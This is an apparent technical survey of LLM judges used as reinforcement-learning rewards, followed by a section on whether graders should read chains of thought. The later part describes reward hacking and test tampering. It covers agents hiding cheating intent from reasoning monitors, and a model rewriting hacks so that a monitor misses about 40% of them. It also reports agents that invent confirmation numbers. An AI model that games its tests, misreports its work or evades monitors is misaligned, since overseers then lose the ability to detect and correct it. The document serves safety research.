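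GRPO can't learn from the differences between answers when the judge gives them all the same score. If four answers deserve 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 but the judge gives each of them 10 out of 10, every advantage is zero. Errors that differ between rollouts of the same prompt remain in the advantages, and GRPO magnifies them when the answers are about equally good. This can happen with SWE-TRACE's rubric scores when every rollout fails.

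The scale also matters when developers add the judge's score to another reward. Suppose answer A gets 0.6 from the judge and a bonus of 0.15 for correct formatting, while B gets 0.8 and no bonus. B has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.75. If the judge used only half of its scale, it would give 0.3 and 0.4, and A would have the higher total, 0.45 to 0.40. Adding the same constant to both of the judge's scores would still leave the gap between the totals unchanged. Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more influence to prompts where the judge's scores are more spread out.

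### Agreement with physicians

The best data on how closely judges agree with experts comes from medicine. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 score of 0.709 against physicians' judgments, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to physicians' agreement with each other. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

Percent agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because answers usually meet most of their criteria. *MAM-AI* (2026) tests five judges on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts, in which physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.435.

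Newer figures are in the same range. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) tested graders on 52 HealthBench cases. They scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports results on 82,500 verdicts about Chinese clinical answers, where GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against two groups of physicians and the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777.

Experts disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match them. When two physicians graded the same Japanese answers for *JHealthBench-L*, they agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, out of a maximum of 1, so a reward from a single physician would be noisy too.

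Averages also hide large differences between criteria. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, found that LLM judges matched human evaluators on fewer than half of the criteria, and that no judge recognised any demographic bias in the answers. Yet the judges agreed with each other more than the humans did, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. Judges can do much better when the task is clearer. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time.

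Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *MAM-AI*, GPT-5 credited nearly 19 percentage points fewer criteria than the physicians did, while the largest open models credited more. By the first derivation, GPT-5 must have rejected at least about a quarter of the criteria that physicians accepted. If this strictness applied evenly to all answers in a group, GRPO would cancel much of it. Benchmark scores are not corrected in this way, and according to *EvidenceAgentBench*, replacing the judge in another health benchmark changed the pass rates of three of the four models tested by 9 to 22 points.

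### Rules that judges apply alone but not in a list

An LLM judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on a single rule with their verdicts on a list of rules that included it. The study used 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

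In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention seeing a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked all 57 rules together, it wrote "I don't see major violations" and cleared the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, which several rubric experiments have used as a training judge, did the same with an answer urging a tipsy passenger to take over driving from someone drunker.

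The inconsistency was almost always toward leniency, and it increased with the length of the list for every model tested. This matters for rubrics because many methods put all the criteria in one prompt, and RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. The effect may be weaker for rubrics, since most of their criteria require content, while most of these rules forbid something. It would be most harmful for penalties. Suppose a judge catches harmful advice 90% of the time when that is all it checks for and 60% of the time when the check is part of a list, with no false alarms in either case. The factor $1-a-b$ for that criterion would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

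Checking each rule separately avoids the problem but takes more judge calls. With 16 answers per question, 57 rules would take 912 calls instead of 16. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way takes less compute, but Liao and colleagues found that it didn't reliably help. Training the judge and rewriting the rules more clearly improved consistency. Unclear rules are common. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, five judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 real conversations. The models disagreed in more than half of the cases for 20 of the rules.

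The wording and format of the question can also change a judge's score. Möller and Ostermann (2026) found systematic differences between the grades a model gives on a scale of 1 to 5 and those the same model gives by answering true or false. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the main failures of rubric judges, along with scales whose boundaries between scores don't match those human graders use. A developer who keeps the prompt and format fixed during training will avoid switching between standards, but may use a poor one throughout.

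*TrustJudge* measures contradictions between a judge's ratings and its direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the two conflicted in 23.3% of cases, for example when the higher-rated answer lost the direct comparison. A fix that needs no extra training or human labels reduced this to 14.9%. It also reduced violations of transitivity, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from 15.2% to 4.4%.

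A single overall score may also depend on things the rubric doesn't mention. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examines four judges given five criteria on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. Their verdicts on the criteria left about 55% of the variation in their overall verdicts unexplained. Some of this unexplained variation may reflect good judgement, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by letting the judge weigh the criteria itself, but the person who writes the rubric doesn't control it.

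### Reading a small judge's internal states

Judging each criterion separately would take less compute with a very small judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, an answer and one criterion, then had it write "yes" or "no", compared the probabilities it gave to those two words, or used a *probe*. A probe is a simple linear classifier that uses the model's internal state after processing the prompt to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged.

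The team tested these methods on answers to 300 science questions with rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, then used the probes as GRPO rewards for Qwen3-4B-Base. GPT-4o graded the trained policies from 0 to 1.

| Size of judge | Macro-F1, written verdict | Macro-F1, word probabilities | Macro-F1, probe | Policy's score after training with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
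| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The written verdicts of the smallest models are about as good as giving every criterion the same verdict, but their internal states contain much of the information needed to judge well. A probe that reads the internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.805 after training on labels for only 100 questions. Its score fell to 0.741 when the test also included answers from two unfamiliar model families.

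Every probe improved the policy, which scored 0.232 before training, but the most accurate one, with 8 billion parameters, improved it least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many rollouts scores near the ends of the scale, which left GRPO little difference to learn from. That would be the problem of ties from the second derivation, which a test of accuracy on single criteria doesn't detect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise found that changes to a judge can affect its accuracy and its usefulness in training differently.

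Labeling 500 answers with GPT-4o for the probe cost about $2.43. Judging during training took 2.3 hours with the probe, compared with 25 hours with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because judging overlaps with other work. The policy trained with the larger judge scored 0.594, lower than the 0.643 reached with the best probe.

That comparison favours the probe, because GPT-4o provided both the probe's training labels and the final grades, while the larger judge wasn't trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Other checks suggest the improvement over the untrained policy is real. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, and in a blind test members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions. The probe's macro-F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with experts. A human who checked 600 of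 GPT-4o's verdicts on a separate dataset agreed with 90.9% of them, with strict requirements given more weight.

### Scores that work as probabilities

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested whether better calibration makes a better reward. The authors' company, FuturixAI, built a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads an answer and returns the probability that it is correct, without generating any text. The judge reads each answer twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and the two results are averaged to remove any bias towards one position. A two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then converts the average into a calibrated probability.

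They compared it with an ordinary judge based on the same model. The ordinary judge used the probabilities of the option letters as its scores and received the same corrections. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each reward for 100 steps on mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten score ranges, between a judge's scores and the share of correct answers.

| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
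|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Match with the known answer | – | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as an answer key, without having access to it. Its calibration error was half the ordinary judge's, but it improved accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise for a single run. The second derivation helps explain why the gain was so small. The ordinary judge's scores averaged 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the calibrated judge, but subtracting the group's mean removes any shortfall that all the answers share.

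GRPO uses the ranking within a group, where the calibrated judge's lead was smaller. In groups of eight with one correct answer, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. In 57% of groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so ranking them wasn't useful. The team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would have magnified meaningless differences between each judge's scores in those groups.

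Calibration can also fail when the problems change. In a second experiment, the team trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, with added credit for partial progress. The judge's estimates averaged 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct, and it recognised just 65% of the correct ones. MATH-500 accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer key, a difference also within the noise. On code, only 74% of the answers that the judge originally scored above 0.9 were correct, probably because the judge can't run them. Refitting the formula with 100 labelled answers reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

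Calibration requires a few hundred labels, more labels whenever the task changes, and a second large GPU to run the judge. It is most worthwhile when a score has to mean the same thing across prompts, such as when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold or adds the judge's score to another reward.

### Several judges in one reward

Using several judges could average out their individual errors. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this in *Judging the Judges*, using the data and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges separately. HealthBench scores rose from 25.7% before training to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the judge, so the smallest gain was less than half the largest.

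Their method, RaRE, combines two judges and takes account of how sure each one is. A judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, and the team records the probability it assigns to each rating. Let $E_j$ be judge j's average rating under those probabilities and $V_j$ their variance. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, and another is split evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge's rating has a weight of 1. The second judge's rating has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, which gives a reward of 0.73. This is slightly closer to the confident judge's rating than the 0.70 that a plain average would give.

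RaRE also ignores answers whose scores differ too much between judges. For medicine, the limit is 1.2 points on the five-point scale. An answer over the limit gets the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero. The table gives HealthBench scores from GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, and from GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not a training judge.

| Judges used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
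|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% | – |
| Same, ignoring disagreements | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% | – |
| Same, ignoring disagreements (RaRE) | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Plain averaging did worse than the better judge alone. Ignoring disagreements helped both pairs, but the Gemini and DeepSeek pair still did worse than DeepSeek alone with the outside grader. RaRE came first with both graders. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge, but the difference was not significant over five runs.

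The results are sensitive to the disagreement limit. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4% without a limit, 33.0% with the chosen limit and 27.3% with a slightly looser limit that ignored only 2% of answers. Ignoring so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of these gaps, and perhaps some of RaRE's lead.

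Much of the disagreement also comes from one judge being more lenient. In four further runs, with a newer DeepSeek model as the second judge, RaRE ignored about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. If one judge rates three answers 5, 4 and 3 and the other rates them 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, RaRE would ignore all three, even though the judges agree on the order and GRPO would learn the same thing from either. Subtracting each judge's average before comparing their ratings would avoid this.

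Ignoring an answer can also discard a judge's correct verdict. One rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. RaRE neither rewarded nor penalised the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the method could hide safety problems that only one judge notices.

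Judging 6,400 answers with RaRE cost $4.46, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Using only GPT-4o, a stronger judge, cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy. Calling RaRE's two judges one after the other doubled the typical wait for a batch of rewards from one second to two.

A second judge adds more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Podkopaev (2026) argues in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* that a panel should give less weight to judges whose verdicts are highly correlated. Repeated runs of one judge are an extreme case, since they can remove its random errors but not its biases. They can still help when random errors are the main problem. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, uses judges to check the products' output for failures, and at first only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were correct. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that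 the company began requiring a unanimous verdict from repeated runs, chose a judge model for each kind of failure and softened the rubrics. Together these changes raised the share of correct warnings to 49%, and the judges still caught every severe failure in a synthetic test set.

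## Whether the grader should read the model's reasoning

A judge might score more accurately if it could read the policy's private reasoning as well as its output. Some developers withhold the reasoning from the judge to keep it useful for monitoring. They read it, or have another model read it, to notice when a policy is cheating or deceiving users. If the reasoning affects the reward, the policy may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

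### What a reward does to a chain of thought

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating reduced the cheating somewhat but taught the model to hide its intent when it still cheated.

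An example shows why this can happen. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests 30% of the time by honest work and 90% of the time by tampering with them. It earns 1 point for a pass and loses 1 point whenever a monitor reading its reasoning finds a plan to tamper. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average. Tampering earns −0.1 if the agent states its plan in its reasoning and 0.9 if it doesn't, so the best strategy is to tamper without mentioning it. If the grader instead checks the agent's actions and applies the same penalty to the fraction d of tampering it catches, tampering earns 0.9 − d, and honest work earns more when d is above 0.6.

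In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well its training monitor caught reward hacks that a model had tried to disguise. The company took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. The monitor still flagged every hack as a severe issue after one rewrite, but it no longer flagged about 40% of them as severe when the model had up to 50 rewrites and could see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor. A policy trained against it would get far more than 50 attempts, though it wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

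### Hidden reasoning, visible steps and actions

A process grader might read three kinds of material, and the objection applies mainly to one of them, hidden reasoning. Users don't need this text to be tidy or polite, and its value to a monitor depends on the policy having no incentive to polish it. OpenAI recommends leaving it unrestricted and having a separate model summarize it for users if it is unfit to show them.

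Solution steps shown to the user are part of the output. A student needs the steps of a worked solution to be correct, which is a good reason to grade them, as step-wise rubrics and proof grading do. The policy may learn to write steps that only look convincing, but any graded output carries that risk, and the developer can still inspect the hidden reasoning.

A grader can often check the effects of an agent's actions, such as searches, file edits and payments, against logs. Anthropic added training environments that penalise Mythos Preview for actions such as gaining unauthorised privileges or destroying files to get around an obstacle. These environments don't reward finishing the task, because such a reward could encourage the model to do the same things covertly. Grading actions can also make monitoring harder, since developers monitor actions too and an agent might switch to subtler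 ones. Even so, a successful penalty on deleting files prevents the deletions, whereas an agent that learns only to stop mentioning deletion in its reasoning may still delete files.

The boundaries are clear only if the policy keeps its reasoning separate from its answer. Many small models in published experiments write both as one text, and DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether the "trajectories" that V4's judge grades include hidden reasoning. Even when the reasoning is separate, the training code has to remove it before passing the rollout to the grader, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have failed to do this consistently.

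### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had read chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning, against company policy. According to its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI found the fault when it scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading. According to the news summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the fault affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models and some mini models from GPT-5.3 to 5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The affected samples were a small fraction of each model's training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

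OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. It first compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect. OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. Finally, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

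OpenAI also described experiments in which various amounts of training on graded reasoning failed to change properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The company concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

### What the tests could miss

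Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about rare statements, which averages can easily miss.

Suppose the policy writes that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the score only in those rollouts. The policy might learn to stop writing such statements without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed such statements.

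The comparison of graders can't exclude such an effect. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, a further 1% caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect. One percent of 1.5% is 1.5 rollouts in 10,000, or 1.5 billion tokens in a training run of ten trillion (Redwood's guess at the scale). Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the problem has used. The review also uses 1.5 in 10,000 for the scenario about power, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so the figure there is ten times too high and the argument is weaker.

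Redwood assumes that the pressure on the reasoning is proportional to the reasoning's share of the variation in reward. This may not hold under GRPO, which magnifies small differences in score between outputs that are otherwise equally good. If the reasoning changed one score in such a group, that change would determine the group's whole update.

Even in Redwood's scenario, the model's reasoning would probably reveal a plan to do something damaging. Developers would mainly lose evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

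### Anthropic's larger exposure

Anthropic disclosed a similar error a month earlier. It had given reward code, including preference models in some cases, access to the chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

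When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model's answers didn't get worse, so the original wording didn't contain hidden information that was useful for solving them. This gives only limited reassurance, because the test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete.

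Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had exposed the model's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the graders. This would miss a fault affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would have at most a 1% chance of catching the Opus 4.6 error. A more sensitive check is to alter the reasoning in many rollouts, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes.

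The problem continued in later models. According to Webull, a brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic estimates that reasoning leaked into at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

### Right answers that hide unsound work

Hiding all of the work from graders also has a drawback, because they can then reward correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In a "miracle step", the model writes several confused lines and then suddenly produces the correct result. The team asked a small model for answers without any reasoning and kept its 64 most likely guesses. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. The model may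 therefore have remembered some answers from its earlier training.

Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's right answers had all relied on unsound reasoning, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them through flawed reasoning.

Mang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward model that read the whole response and scored it from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. Compared with training on answers alone, this cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. The share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and also judged soundness. Because a problem counts if a single attempt is approved, the judge's occasional errors can add up. If it wrongly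 approved 1% of unsound solutions, a problem with 100 of them would have a 63% chance of passing by mistake.

The result also shows that grading and monitoring can conflict. A policy that recalls an answer can then earn the rubric's reward by writing a valid derivation. The derivation makes the solution more useful to a student, but it hides from a monitor that the policy already had the answer. Grading only a separate written solution, and not the hidden reasoning, would avoid this conflict. The experiment can't show whether that would work as well, because the policy wrote its reasoning and solution as one text.

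Another safeguard is to reward the reasoning only when the final answer is correct. *LongTraceRL* (2026) describes a reward for mentioning the people, places and other entities on the correct chain of evidence. Only responses with a correct final answer can earn it, so a policy can't make up for a wrong answer by listing names from the documents. A policy with a correct answer can still list extra names to raise its reward, and the rule doesn't keep the reasoning reliable as evidence for a monitor.

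A grader can see much of an agent's unsound work without reading its hidden reasoning. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked whether customer-service agents handling airline bookings and retail orders followed company policy, and whether what the agents told customers matched the policy, the data and the actions taken. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. For example, an agent can invent a confirmation number and still pass because it left the database in the right state.

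The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, and because a manual review found faults in the benchmark. Cao and colleagues also measured agents rather than training them. Still, their checks mostly compare messages and actions with records, which a grader could do without reading the model's reasoning.

### How output grading can still shape reasoning

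Training still affects reasoning that is hidden from the grader, because an outcome reward applies to the whole rollout. If candid reasoning about a shortcut tends to precede outputs that score badly, training makes both the candour and the outputs less likely. OpenAI describes this indirect pressure and adds that limits on reasoning length could also make models write down less of their reasoning. In two of its large training runs, though, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

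*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training on verifiable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor early in training, but that the effect depends strongly on the training data. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* finds that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsense phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning is more legible, but legible reasoning can still omit important information.

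The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit a coding environment. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model trained without it reasoned openly about the exploit. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which had not learned the exploit. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

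Redwood Research suspects that indirect effects matter more than the accidents at Anthropic. Claude models sometimes reason in their answers and don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering, so training on answers could also affect their reasoning. Models also learn by imitating earlier models' transcripts, and Anthropic traces some of Mythos Preview's training data back to models that had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore fix every faulty grader and still have a model that leaves things out of its reasoning.
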